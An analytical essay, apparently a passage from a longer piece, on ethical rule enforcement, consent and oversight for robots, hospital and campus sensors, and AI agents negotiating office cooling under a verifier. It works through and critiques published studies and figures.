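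To test the enforcer, the researchers generated 750 cases with random combinations of conditions. A small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 4, stood in for the humanoid, and software simulated what it perceived. The enforcer produced the expected obligation in all 750 cases. The expected obligations came from the rules themselves, so the test shows that the software executes the rules faithfully. De Sanctis and colleagues take the result as evidence that the system enforces ethical principles effectively, but a robot whose rules required it to encourage a patient in pain would pass the same test.

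The robot received a task soon after conditions changed, in 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. The state machine accounted for an average of 1.68 milliseconds of this delay. The measurement stops when the task arrives, so it leaves out the time a real robot needs to finish a movement or come to a safe stop.

The researchers also generated 110 artificial rule sets with 10 to 60 rules and up to 20 clauses per rule. The state machine's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. This growth hardly matters for the rehabilitation robot, whose rules have 23 clauses. The state machine took 3 milliseconds with a rule set of about that size and 15 milliseconds with one comparable to the largest set the researchers found in the literature, which has 39 rules for a car.

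A trial on ARI, a humanoid from PAL Robotics, was much more limited. It demonstrated only S2 and left out the one-minute rest because the prototype doesn't yet implement time limits. ARI showed an exercise and asked how to proceed when the conditions required it. The trial shows that the enforcer can be connected to a real humanoid, but the paper reports no session with a patient.

De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The nine rules may not cover every situation that matters ethically, and the enforcer cannot correct behaviour that no rule covers. The researchers chose the experts for convenience, and the experts' views are subjective. The main experiments used one arrangement of computers in a controlled setting.

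### Changing the rules during operation

The rules are in a file on a server, separate from the robot's code and the enforcer's code. Someone can upload a new version while the robot is working. De Sanctis and colleagues present this as a way to add or remove rules as circumstances change, but they did not test a change during a session. Their scaling tests loaded a different rule set before each experiment, which shows only that the server accepts many rule sets.

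Those tests could not determine how the robot should handle a rule change made while it is working. For example, if somebody deletes S5 one minute into a five-minute attempt to wake a patient, it is unclear whether the robot should still alert the nurse at the end.

In this design, "SLEEC experts" write and revise the rules, and an administrator sets the configuration and reads the logs. Patients and nurses have neither role. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest that later versions could adapt the rules to individual users, or let a user negotiate an obligation with the robot. For example, a patient could reasonably turn off the robot's encouragement.

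The administrator's access also needs limits. A useful log would record the reasons for each of the enforcer's decisions, such as a patient's pain or low glucose. The administrator could then read health data that S3 would stop the robot from sharing.

### When a condition is a matter of degree

S6 lets a patient have a different approved meal if they are "particularly distressed". The enforcer accepts only true or false, so somebody has to decide how much distress is enough. The curtain rule similarly has a robot open an undressed user's curtains on request only if the user is "highly distressed". Assadi and Inverardi propose handling that phrase with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1.

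The method first converts the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature into degrees of membership in categories such as "medium" and "high". For a 40-year-old, a heart rate of 90 to 153 is medium and anything above 180 is high. If the degrees change linearly between 153 and 180, a rate of 162 is two-thirds medium and one-third high.

Next come rules that combine the categories. One of them concludes that distress is high if the user is old and all three of the other readings are high. A rule's weight $w_i$ is the lowest of its four degrees of membership, so one poor match is enough to weaken it. Each rule also has an output $D_i$, which is 0.2 for low distress, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. The final score is the weighted average

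$$D^{*} = \frac{\sum_i w_i D_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

(Assadi and Inverardi allow for 243 rules, but four inputs with three categories each give only 81 combinations. The larger figure seems to count the output as a fifth input.)

In the paper's example, the score is 0.635 and the threshold is 0.6, so the robot treats the user as highly distressed and opens the curtains. The paper justifies the threshold by stating that the "high" category dominates above 0.6, but its formula suggests otherwise. If only the medium and high rules apply, equal weights give a score of 0.65, and at 0.635 the medium rules still have 55% of the weight. With a threshold of 0.65, the robot would have left the curtains closed. Fuzzy logic makes the decision explicit and adjustable, which is useful to an inspector, but a person still has to choose the threshold.

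The choice of measurements matters at least as much. A patient who has just finished training may have a high heart rate and a raised temperature without being upset, and under S6 they could then get a different meal. A patient who is grieving may also have normal readings. Assadi and Inverardi do not show how they calculated the 0.635 and report no trial with users, so there is no evidence yet that the score tracks what people would call distress.

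The treatment of "dressed" is better because the user sets the values. In one example, a top counts for 0.4, trousers or a skirt count for 0.5, and the user wants a total of at least 0.8 before the curtains open. A T-shirt with trousers is enough, at 0.9. Another person could set a different threshold for religious reasons or from preference.

### Cameras on hospital wards

Hospitals already monitor patients with automated systems, although these follow alarm settings and not explicit ethical rules. *AI-based patient monitoring for fall prevention in stroke patients* (Danial, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a year's use of one such system in a six-bed stroke unit at a Malaysian public hospital. A sensor on the ceiling or high on the wall films each monitored bed. Software alerts staff when the patient sits up, tries to get out of bed or falls, and staff set its sensitivity according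 to the patient's risk of falling.

A Korean cancer ward used a similar system in eight shared rooms. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*, compared falls there before and after its introduction. The supplier is among the authors' affiliations in both studies. The two hospitals made different choices about consent and control:

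| | Malaysian stroke unit | Korean cancer ward |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | from each patient or a legal representative, before monitoring began | in writing, during admission |
| Who saw the images | staff at the observation counter, blurred | nurses, as blurred live video of all eight rooms |
| Who could switch it off | staff, at a control panel | no individual off switch described; closing the curtains for a procedure blurred the image further |
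| Storage | recording stopped when staff switched monitoring off | deletion after one day |

The Malaysian unit admitted 737 patients that year, but only 30 took part. Danial and colleagues attribute this mainly to high turnover, which made asking for consent slow and difficult. Stroke patients often cannot consent for themselves, so representatives could agree on their behalf. Staff could withdraw a patient who regained consciousness and objected. This protects patients' choice better than a form signed at admission, when people may feel they have to agree to everything. But a hospital that followed the same procedure would leave most of its patients unmonitored unless it had more staff to ask for consent.

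Danial and colleagues report an 83% reduction in falls, from six in the ward in 2023 to one under the system in 2024. The comparison is misleading because the earlier figure covers the whole ward and the later one only 30 patients. One fall among 30 patients is a rate of 3.3%, while six falls would be 0.8% if the ward had about 737 admissions in 2023 too. These figures don't show a reduction, but they don't show that the system caused falls either, since most of the monitored patients were at high risk.

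The system raised 1,439 alerts. Staff responded to 732 and judged 67 of them false. Danial and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 4.7% of all alerts, but staff could hardly have verified alerts they did not attend. The rate among attended alerts is 9.2%. The median response took 21 seconds. The one patient who fell had been sitting on the edge of the bed with relatives present and stood up suddenly. Staff reached him within 29 seconds.

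The Korean results are more informative because the groups were much larger. Lee and colleagues matched 3,002 admissions after the cameras arrived with 3,002 from before. There were 17 falls with the cameras and 20 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for patients' weight and risk scores, the estimated odds of a fall were 1.48 times as high with the cameras (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 3.60), so the true effect could be a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. One likely reason for the lack of a clear benefit is that the software was designed to detect people squatting, bending, or sitting or lying on the floor, when it is often too late to prevent a fall.

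Both systems also observe people who are not patients. The Malaysian software recognises staff by their uniforms, cancels the alert when one arrives and records the response time. It stores no names or clear faces, but a manager with the rota for a six-bed unit could probably work out who had been slow. Danial and colleagues consider the response times useful for evaluating performance. They describe telling staff about the tracking but mention no arrangement for visitors, such as the relatives who were there when the patient fell. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*, a 2026 review, found that doctors thought video monitoring might intrude on them more than on patients.

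Ceiling sensors can also detect movement without a camera. *Investigating the Implementation and Impact of AI-Assisted Fall Prevention in Hospitals* (2026) describes a system being studied in Swedish hospitals that emits electromagnetic waves and records neither video nor sound. The study has not reported results yet. If the sensors work as well as cameras, they would be a better choice for bedrooms.

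### The right to have a bedroom camera switched off

English mental health hospitals have argued about these issues more openly, because many of them put cameras in patients' bedrooms. The best-known system, Oxevision (now called LIO), uses an infrared sensor and a camera to check on patients and measure their breathing and pulse. Two National Health Service trusts, which run local hospitals, have adopted opposite defaults for it. RDaSH's *Vision based patient monitoring system VBPMS policy* requires explicit consent before staff activate the system and forbids using it by default on every patient. A leaflet from CNTW (2025) tells patients that they may ask for the system to be turned off, and that their clinicians will then discuss whether that is "clinically appropriate".

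So the two policies differ on whether a patient who says nothing is monitored. At CNTW, a patient who objects may still be monitored. Even if clinicians agree to switch the system off, staff turn it on again while the patient is away overnight, and the nurse in charge discusses the setting when the patient returns. According to the leaflet, the system deletes clear video after 24 hours, but staff can request clips after a safety incident. Patients have a right to know if a safety review uses the recordings.

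Stop Oxevision's *Open letter on the use of Oxevision in inpatient settings* objects to round-the-clock surveillance without continuing consent or an assessment of each patient. *Video-Algorithmic Patient Monitoring in Mental Health Inpatient Settings* (2026) describes a workshop on similar technology. Hospital managers and technologists, who would buy such a system, broadly supported testing it, while nurses and patients, who would work or live under it, were mostly negative.

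NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* requires hospitals to define a system's intended use when they buy it, because many of these products can do several things. Patients and inspectors can then compare later uses with that definition. The care regulator, CQC, has also issued guidance, *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, partly in response to complaints that the technology amounts to unjustifiable surveillance.

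Patients can use their rights only if they know what the camera does. Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026), in *A response to “Surveillance is not safety”*, defend their earlier interviews at a high-secure psychiatric hospital, where most staff and patients found Oxevision acceptable. They confirm that the system failed to detect one patient's deterioration before the patient died, and that staff and patients often misunderstood how it worked. Some staff had reassured patients that the camera was not recording them all the time, which critics said misrepresented the system. CNTW's leaflet describes 24 hours of stored video, so patients there have good reason to doubt such a reassurance.

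## Sensors and robots on university campuses

People who work in a university building may not know that it contains sensors, whereas a patient on a psychiatric ward can ask staff to switch off the bedroom camera. In the summer of 2020, computer science staff and students at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh moved into a new building, TCS Hall, and found small sensor units on the walls and ceilings of its corridors, meeting rooms and private offices. MIT Technology Review reported on the resulting dispute in April 2023, and Slashdot's *Inside the Bitter Campus Privacy Battle Over Smart Building Sensors* reproduces a long extract.

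The units, called Mites, are about the size of a light switch. Yuvraj Agarwal, a computer science professor, and his doctoral student Sudershan Boovaraghavan led the project. The researchers have reported 314 units and, in the poster *End to End Support for Privacy in the Internet of Things*, more than 330. The ambition predates the building; Campus Technology's *Security vs. Innovation* (2015) describes a Google-funded plan to "saturate" the campus with sensors and let anyone there build applications on them.

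### One sensor for many purposes

Most building sensors serve one purpose, such as measuring carbon dioxide to adjust the ventilation. A Mites unit has nine sensors, including a microphone, an infrared sensor and a thermometer, and software uses the combined readings to infer what is happening nearby. A single unit of an earlier prototype of this kind, placed in a kitchenette, could detect the use of the tap, soap dispenser, kettle, microwave and fridge.

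General-purpose sensors are useful for research but hard to govern because they can be put to new uses after installation. Their makers want people to invent such uses, so NHS England's requirement to define a system's intended use would be difficult to apply to them. Someone who agrees to a sensor that controls the lights has not agreed to one that counts how often they make tea, even though the hardware is the same.

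According to the report, the units measure 12 types of data. A description quoted by a Slashdot reader lists temperature, humidity, pressure, magnetic fields, vibration, motion, light, electromagnetic noise, sound, heat, Wi-Fi signal strength and nearby Bluetooth devices. Bluetooth devices differ from the other items because a phone or a pair of headphones usually belongs to one person.

The unit sends out statistics such as the minimum, maximum, average and standard deviation instead of raw readings. It also applies a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and groups the results. The output is described as "non-reconstructable", meaning nobody could turn it back into a conversation.

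Later work by the same group gives reason to doubt claims of this kind. *Kirigami* tested common ways of reducing audio to statistics and frequencies against modern speech recognition. The usual measure is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of words spoken, $S$ the number the software replaced with a wrong word, $D$ the number it missed and $I$ the number it invented. After the researchers had tuned the speech recognisers on this kind of data, the average rate was 44.43%. The software therefore recovered at least 55% of the words correctly, which is often enough to learn what a conversation was about.

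*Kirigami* proposes a filter that removes speech before any other processing and is small enough to run on the sensor's own processor. With the filter, the word error rate rose to 101.40%, which is possible because the software can invent words. Activity recognition on the remaining sound was still 76.0% accurate. The occupants who distrusted the microphone in 2020 had a reasonable technical concern, although these results don't prove that anyone could recover speech from the units in TCS Hall, whose summaries may be coarser than the ones tested.

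### What the occupants were asked

The units were installed before people moved in, and objectors complained that nobody had asked for their consent. The researchers put up signs in corridors, stairwells and some rooms, and later added a QR code linking to 20 pages of questions and answers. Some visitors found the signs easy to miss and hard to understand. Agarwal explained the project at a town hall meeting in April 2021, months after the building opened.

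David Widder, a doctoral student in software engineering, became one of the most vocal critics. "It's not okay to install these by default," he told MIT Technology Review, and he did not want other employers to follow the example of putting networked sensors in offices without asking. An off switch would probably not have satisfied him, because he objected to the default. Other people can also see when someone switches a sensor off, and a student who disables a professor's experiment has more to lose than somebody who unplugs a speaker at home, because that professor may later judge the student's work.

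In an office assigned to one person, an occupancy sensor records when that person is at work, and a year of its readings is an attendance record. Leaving out names doesn't prevent this, since anyone with the room list can put them back. Defenders of the units could reply that modern offices already have motion detectors for the lights, and that a sensor which detects only that a room is occupied doesn't identify who is in it. That is a good argument for a lecture hall, but not for a single-person office.

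The two sides had not reached agreement by April 2023. The report describes accusations of bullying, vandalism, misinformation and workplace retaliation, and says the two sides had incompatible ideas of when consent is necessary. Agarwal still hoped the process could be a blueprint for smaller universities. The research continued, and *Enabling System Support for General-Purpose Sensing in Smart Environments* (Boovaraghavan, 2024) presents the deployment of more than 300 units as a demonstration of its approach.

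In *Perceived Surveillance and the Boundaries of Acceptable Data Collection in Smart Buildings*, Lamsal (2026) blames the conflict on poor consultation, not on the technology. Lamsal had built a system that uses radar sensors to show students which study rooms are free, and had consulted likely users early on. The comparison is a little unfair to the Mites team, because Lamsal's system has no microphone and clearly benefits the people it senses. Consultation would have helped in TCS Hall, but it might also have led people to ask for different hardware.

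### When a university says that it is not doing research

Carnegie Mellon's sensors were part of a research project, which brings some outside scrutiny. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge, and they protect its subjects if the researchers interact with them or handle identifiable private information about them. An ethics board (an institutional review board) decides whether a study qualifies and what consent it needs. A university that installs the same sensors to manage its floor space may not need to ask the board.

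In October 2022, David Luzzi, a senior administrator at Northeastern University in Boston, had sensors installed overnight under graduate students' desks (von Hippel, 2022, *It's Not Science, Just Surveillance (and it's Under Your Desk)*). Some of the students studied privacy and security. According to Inside Higher Ed, Luzzi told the students that he needed no approval because the university was monitoring "heat sources" and not people, and that "we are not doing science here". Students wrote the second remark on a campus window. They also arranged a few dozen of the sensors on the floor to spell "NO!", and Northeastern removed the sensors.

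Luzzi may have been right about the rules, but the argument about heat sources is bad, because a heat source that spends eight hours at a student's desk is probably the student. The argument also has the odd consequence that a professor who wanted to publish a paper about desk use might have to justify the sensors to a board, while a manager who could use the same readings to take desks away would not.

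Other universities have gone ahead with occupancy sensors. The National Association of Science Writers' *UC San Diego's expanded on-campus surveillance raises privacy and retaliation concerns* describes the extension of these sensors from gyms and libraries, where they had been since 2018, to more than 100 academic, research and administrative buildings. Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) installed sensors on several floors of three buildings in April 2025 and planned to leave them there until summer 2026. Managers would then analyse how people had used the space.

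VCU's end date is a useful safeguard that TCS Hall could have copied. But the purpose of the readings deserves as much attention as their privacy. VCU wants to rethink the design of its academic and administrative space, so staff could lose offices because of data that never identified anyone. A department that works partly from home would have good reason to ask for the numbers and check them.

### Notice for people who only pass through

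Employees may be able to discuss sensors through a union or at a town hall meeting, but visitors depend on posted notices. The University of Leeds' *Frequently asked questions* covers studies that detect people's phones to learn how crowds move through complex buildings. People can opt out by turning off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. This is simple and needs no registration, but visitors have to do it themselves, and it can disconnect a hearing aid. It also protects only people who read the notice before they reach the sensor.

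In a survey of 81 occupants of Newcastle University's Urban Sciences Building, which is full of sensors, only about one in five was familiar with the data the building collected and knew that some of it related to them. Respondents became more concerned after the researchers explained the data and its risks. A building manager therefore can't infer from a lack of complaints that people accept the sensors.

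A different team at Carnegie Mellon addressed this problem in the Personalized Privacy Assistant Project. Because people cannot keep up with all the ways devices collect data about them, the project proposes software agents that learn a person's privacy preferences, configure many settings semi-automatically and make many decisions on the person's behalf. For sensors in buildings, the agent is a phone app called the IoT (Internet of Things) Assistant.

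The app depends on a registry, a database in which the owners of sensors describe what they have installed. It works roughly as follows:

1. The owner of a sensor publishes an entry stating where it is, what it collects and for what purpose, and any settings that people can change.
2. A visitor's phone looks up the entries for the place where the visitor is.
3. The app shows the entries that this person is likely to care about, so that a thermometer does not take up the same attention as a microphone.
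4. If the sensor offers a choice, the app passes on the visitor's decision.

A sensor registry is better than a laminated sign because it reaches people who walk past the sign, and one notice could replace 300 identical ones. An entry can also contain most of the details needed to judge a flow of information under contextual integrity, such as the recipient and the purpose. But a registry lists only the sensors that somebody has registered, and the owners with the most to hide are the least likely to register theirs. Without a legal duty to register, an empty screen could mean either that the room has no sensors or that nobody has registered them.

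Visitors must also have a phone, install the app and trust it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Privacy Policy* (2020) for the system covers personal data that the university collects through it, so people who use the app to learn who is collecting data about them add another collector. A design that downloaded the entries for a whole campus and searched them on the phone would minimize this extra collection.

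### A refused location request in TIPPERS

The fourth step works only if the building can act on the answer. In 2016 the team connected the assistant to a building at the University of California, Irvine (Personalized Privacy Assistant Project, *The Internet of Things (IoT) Privacy Infrastructure*). The building's software, TIPPERS, was part of a privacy research programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Mehrotra, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues warn in *TIPPERS* (2016) that detailed sensor data can reveal a person's habits, health and even religion.

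*Towards Privacy-Aware Smart Buildings*, by Pappachan, Degeling and colleagues, describes assistants that capture their users' preferences and communicate them to the building, which enforces them. The people who run the building also set policies for it. These policies can conflict with users' preferences, and the conflicts are hardest to resolve when there is a good reason for the policy.

Suppose a building locates people by the Wi-Fi access points their phones use, and its policy is to locate everyone in an emergency. A doctoral student there tells her assistant that nobody may have her location. The building needs a rule for combining its policy with her preference. A simple rule, made up here for illustration, uses four levels of detail: 0 for no location, 1 for whether she is in the building, 2 for the floor and 3 for the room.

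Let $q$ be the level that somebody requests, $u$ the finest level that she allows for that recipient and purpose, and $b$ the level that the building insists on for them. The software then releases

$$g = \min\big(q,\ \max(b,\ u)\big).$$

In words, the person asking gets what they asked for, up to whatever she allows or the building insists on, whichever is finer. If the building insists on floor level for fire wardens during an alarm and on nothing else, the results are these:

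| Request | $q$ | $b$ | $u$ | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire warden, during an alarm | 3 | 2 | 0 | her floor |
| Fire warden, on an ordinary day | 3 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Colleague's app for finding people | 3 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| The same app, after she allows building level | 3 | 0 | 1 | that she is in the building |

The building's policy overrides her preference in the first row, and her preference takes priority in the next two. This is regimentation, since the software withholds the data before anyone sees it. How well it protects her depends on the values of $b$. A manager who set $b$ to 3 for "security" at all hours would cancel her preference, even though it would still appear on her screen.

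Her assistant should therefore tell her more than "preference saved". It should explain that colleagues and apps cannot see her location, that fire wardens can see which floor her phone is on during an alarm, and that the building records her location either way. The software must already have the data to answer the fire warden, so her refusal limits who receives her location but does not stop the building from collecting it. A hacker, or an administrator with direct access to the database, would bypass the formula.

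Storing less location data could reduce that risk. An evacuation requires only people's current locations, so the software could overwrite old locations every few minutes. It should also log each use of the emergency exception in a record that occupants or their representatives can check, because otherwise the same manager could declare an emergency and read the location data without oversight. Fire wardens should not rely too heavily on the system, because people may leave their phones on another floor and some visitors carry no phone.

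Even this much control is possible only because a phone usually belongs to one person. A Mites unit in a shared office senses everyone together and cannot leave out the one who refused. With $n$ people in the room, the strictest approach is to set $u$ to the lowest level that any of them allows:

$$u = \min(u_1,\ u_2,\ \dots,\ u_n).$$

One person could then switch off the unit for everybody, including a colleague who wants the heating to follow her movements. A majority vote would leave the objector under observation. For shared rooms, it seems better to choose a sensor that few people mind, such as a carbon dioxide meter, than to build an elaborate system of preferences for a microphone. Corridors are harder because the people with a say change every few seconds.

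### A robot on the kerb ramp

Some people affected by a campus machine have no relationship with its operator, so no preference system can reach them. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy road through the campus. A Starship Technologies delivery robot was standing on the kerb ramp she needed to get off the road. By her account, it did not move, and she was stuck in the street as the lights changed. After she described this publicly, the university paused its tests of the robots.

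For a robot near people, stopping is usually the safe choice. It was the dangerous one here, so a general rule such as "stop if a person is close" could have made matters worse. The robot needs a norm about where it stops. In the four-item notation, a ban on waiting at the ramp might be

$$(waiting\_to\_cross;\ F(on\_ramp);\ crossing\_clear;\ report).$$

A robot that is banned from waiting on ramps can still break down or get stuck behind somebody while it is on one, so it also needs a duty to clear the ramp within a few seconds if a person approaches, and a remote operator who receives an alarm if it fails. The ban is easy to apply because the company can mark ramps on the robot's map as places where it must not wait, and no sensor has to recognise a wheelchair.

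Ackerman could not have asked for this norm in advance, because she had not ordered anything and had no account or app. A setting would have been the wrong remedy, since the next wheelchair user would have had to find it too. The protection has to be the default for everyone, so before the first delivery, either the company must write the norm or the university must write it as a condition of letting the robots operate. Wheelchair users would have been obvious people to consult when writing it.

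She would also have had difficulty proving what had happened, because the company holds the footage from a delivery robot's cameras. Laws that give users a right to data from connected products do little for someone who was not the robot's user.

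## An office building where several agents negotiate the cooling

Office workers rarely have a say in how their building is cooled. Their employer signs the lease, and somebody else runs the chiller. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (July 2026), by Ali Ghoroghi of Cardiff University, proposes a way to protect these workers when software agents negotiate the cooling. The paper is a research agenda with illustrative figures, and Ghoroghi has not deployed the system in any building.

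In the main example, four agents negotiate the cooling of a mid-sized office building on a summer afternoon. A grid agent pays the building to use less electricity when the local network is near its peak. The building operator's agent proposes how to run the cooling. A tenant comfort agent represents the occupants under the lease, and a carbon agent tracks the building's emissions. A separate program, the verifier, checks every command before it can reach the equipment, even if all four agents have agreed to it.

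*Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) describes a test of a simpler system in a real office. In a 31-day trial at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one predictive controller ran the air conditioning on two floors. The team estimated that the rooftop cooling units used about 40% less energy at similar comfort. Even with one controller, the researchers had to spend time winning the building operators' trust before they could access secure systems.

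### Two tiers of rules

The parties can change the ordinary rules by consent, which is logged. One of these rules keeps rooms between 21 and 26 °C in summer. The tenant's agent may raise the upper limit by up to one degree during an event that earns compensation, and the software logs each time it does so. Another rule sets the tariff and the payments for reduced demand.

No deal between agents can override the entrenched rules. The most important one forbids temperatures above 28 °C in any occupied zone. Changing it requires notice, the consent of every class of party and sign-off by a human. Three others keep the chiller within safe limits, cap the building's electricity demand and limit the emissions from running it.

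The agents need some rule they can bend within seconds, or they could never agree in time. The ceiling protects people absent from the bargaining, including those who tolerate heat less well than average. Ghoroghi calls 28 degrees a political choice, not a physical constant. But entrenchment makes the figure hard to lower as well as to raise, so if doctors later recommended 27 degrees, the operators could veto the change.

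Research on agent societies has explored this idea before. In *Constitutional Choice*, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) describe immutable rules for enacting and repealing mutable ones as a restraint on autocratic tendencies. They illustrate the danger of majority tyranny with an imagined society of two types of agent, where the rule on citizenship has become mutable. If the 28-degree ceiling were an ordinary rule, a landlord and a tenant company could similarly agree to trade away the comfort of people who work upstairs.

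### Two plans in 47 seconds

At 13:20:00 the grid agent asks the building to cut its demand by 120 kW between 14:00 and 16:00. The contract gives the building 60 seconds to commit. The operator's agent offers 150 kW because the payment rises with the reduction. It would run the chilled water three degrees warmer and let the rooms warm by one degree. The tenant's agent consents to the warmer rooms, and the verifier receives the signed plan at 13:20:15.

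A full simulation of the building would take too long, so the verifier uses a "grey-box" model, a simplified physical model whose constants come from measurements. Raisch, Germann and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control*, give the simplest version, which treats a zone as a single store of heat. Rearranged slightly, it is

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{out} - T}{R} + A\,Q_{sun} + Q_{hvac}.$$

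$T$ is the indoor temperature and $T_{out}$ the outdoor temperature. $R$ is the building's resistance to heat flow, and $C$ is the heat needed to warm the zone by one degree. $A$ is the effective area that lets in the solar radiation $Q_{sun}$. $Q_{hvac}$ is the heat that the equipment adds, which is negative during cooling. With less cooling, the right-hand side grows and the room warms faster. Cooling the building in advance lowers its starting temperature, so it takes longer to get too hot.

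The verifier also declares a margin of error $m$, which it re-estimates every week from its own past errors. In the example, $m$ is 1.0 degree at 95% confidence over four hours. Let $\hat{T}$ be the highest temperature that the model predicts. Once the tenant's agent has granted the extra degree, a plan passes the temperature checks if

$$\hat{T} \leq 27 \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{T} + m \leq 28.$$

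| | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in demand | 150 kW | 120 kW |
| Rise in chilled-water temperature | 3 degrees | 2 degrees |
| Cooling in advance | none | from 13:30 |
| Predicted peak | 27.5 °C | 26.9 °C |
| Peak with the margin added | 28.5 °C | 27.9 °C |
| Outcome | refused at 13:20:19 | accepted and scheduled at 13:20:47 |

The first plan would have failed even with a perfect model, because 27.5 is above the relaxed limit of 27. This contradicts Ghoroghi's statement that the margin "decides the event". The ceiling still limits what the operator can do next. The tenant could consent to a warmer band, since the band is an ordinary rule, but the plan would still break the ceiling once the verifier added the margin.

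Blocking the command in advance is regimentation. The verifier relies on a predicted temperature, which can be wrong, so Ghoroghi's claim that the overheated hour "never occurs" is too strong. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the first plan had about a 16% chance of exceeding 28 degrees and the accepted plan has about a 1.6% chance. The accepted plan also has a 42% chance of exceeding 27 degrees, the limit the tenant's agent agreed to, because the verifier adds no margin when it checks that limit.

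A large reduction in risk is worthwhile, but the worked example checks temperatures only by simulation before the event. A simple controller could be added to restore full cooling if any occupied room reaches, say, 27.5 degrees. The grid would then sometimes get less than it had paid for, but that seems better than overheating the office.

### The same plan with a margin of 1.5 degrees

Ghoroghi concedes that grey-box models commonly have larger margins than the one in the example. The verifier rejects the revised plan with any margin above 1.1 degrees. With a margin of 1.5 degrees, the plan's pessimistic peak is 28.4 degrees.

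| Margin | Highest prediction that can pass | Revised plan with the margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 27.0 °C | 27.9 °C | accepted |
| 1.5 | 26.5 °C | 28.4 °C | refused |
| 2.0 | 26.0 °C | 28.9 °C | refused |

To pass with a margin of 1.5, the operator would have to lower the predicted peak by another 0.4 degrees. Giving up 30 kW and cooling in advance lowered the peak by 0.6 degrees between the first plan and the second. At that rate, another 0.4 degrees would mean giving up at least 20 kW more, so the building could offer about 100 kW at most unless it cooled more beforehand. This is a crude estimate from two invented plans, but it suggests that the building could no longer meet the grid's request for 120 kW.

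At a margin of 2.0, the ceiling already holds predictions to the ordinary limit of 26, so relaxing the band would have no effect and the tenant agent would have nothing to sell.

Published tests suggest that real margins fall both above and below 1.1 degrees. Most report a root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical size of error. If the errors are normally distributed and centred on zero, the 95% margin is about 1.96 times the RMSE, so the revised plan needs a model with an RMSE of 0.56 degrees or less.

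Raisch and colleagues fitted a model slightly more detailed than the one above to 12 days of measurements, then used it to predict temperatures over 24 hours. In three real buildings, the average RMSE was 0.47 to 0.62 degrees, depending on how they estimated the constants, which corresponds to margins of 0.9 to 1.2 degrees. In eight simulated houses, the average was 0.92 to 1.36 degrees, with margins of 1.8 to 2.7. Penuela, Moghimian Hoosh and colleagues (2025), in *Indoor thermal comfort management*, give 0.6 degrees as typical of existing models, a margin of about 1.2.

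None of these figures comes from a four-hour forecast for a cooled office. Raisch and colleagues simulated their houses in winter, and a four-hour forecast may well be more accurate than one for a whole day. The hottest moment in Ghoroghi's first plan comes only 2 hours and 20 minutes after the check. A verifier that declared a separate margin for each point in the forecast could probably use a smaller one for that moment, and so approve more plans without increasing anyone's risk.

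A model can be accurate enough for a controller but not for a verifier. *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024) reports a summer test in an Indiana house where predictions only one step ahead had an RMSE of 0.53 degrees, and it describes this as sufficient for control. A controller can measure the temperature again and correct itself at the next step, but the verifier has to approve two hours of reduced cooling in advance.

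In *Uncertainty-Aware Flexibility of Buildings*, Rousseau, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied how wide margins affect such deals, using data from an occupied apartment in Switzerland. Like Ghoroghi's verifier, their method keeps predictions a safety margin away from the comfort limits. With a comfort range of two degrees and 80% confidence, the apartment could not, on average, guarantee any flexibility more than 16 hours ahead. With a range of one degree and 90% confidence, it could guarantee none.

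Rousseau and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the apartment ignored these errors. The apartment offered the grid more flexibility, but its rooms strayed much further outside the comfort range when it could not readjust its consumption while holding power in reserve. The errors came mostly from what the residents did, which simple models leave out. The equation above also has no term for occupants, such as thirty people in a meeting room.

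The verifier also depends on where the thermometers are. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) found that rooms in the same house warm at different speeds while the cooling is off, and that a single thermostat does not measure these differences. An upper temperature limit for "any occupied zone" protects somebody in a sunny corner office only if that office has its own sensor.

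### Blocking heat and auditing carbon

Ghoroghi would block temperature violations before they happen because the harm is immediate, it falls on people who cannot renegotiate, and the model can check for violations within seconds. Ghoroghi would also block violations of the chiller and peak power limits in advance.

The building checks the carbon account afterwards by comparing metered emissions with its allowance. It does this because a single afternoon adds little carbon, and forecasts of how much carbon the grid emits for each extra unit of electricity are less certain than the thermal model. An agent that keeps deviating loses reputation and can eventually face sanctions, up to exclusion from the system. The carbon account is as hard to amend as the 28-degree ceiling, but the software enforces it less strictly, so how hard a rule is to change and how strictly it is enforced are separate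 decisions.

One of Ghoroghi's open research questions is where to draw the line between blocking and auditing, and how that line should move as the model's confidence changes. A poor thermal model should not push the temperature rule into the audited group, because occupants would then lose the advance check in the buildings where predictions are least reliable. A cut-out that responds to measured temperatures would protect occupants without a forecast.

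### The log and the right to appeal

An append-only log of the event contains both plans, the tenant agent's consent, the model's version and margins, the refusal, the command sent to the chiller and the metered result. Every party bound by the rules can inspect it.

A refusal lists the rules that the plan would break, identifies the binding one and states the margin. The operator can then revise the plan, as it does here, or appeal to an independent audit institution. People decide the appeal, using the verifier's calibration record as evidence. If a drifting sensor or an outdated calibration caused the refusal, the operator is entitled to compensation. An appeal cannot come in time to save the deal, because the 60 seconds will run out long before anyone decides it.

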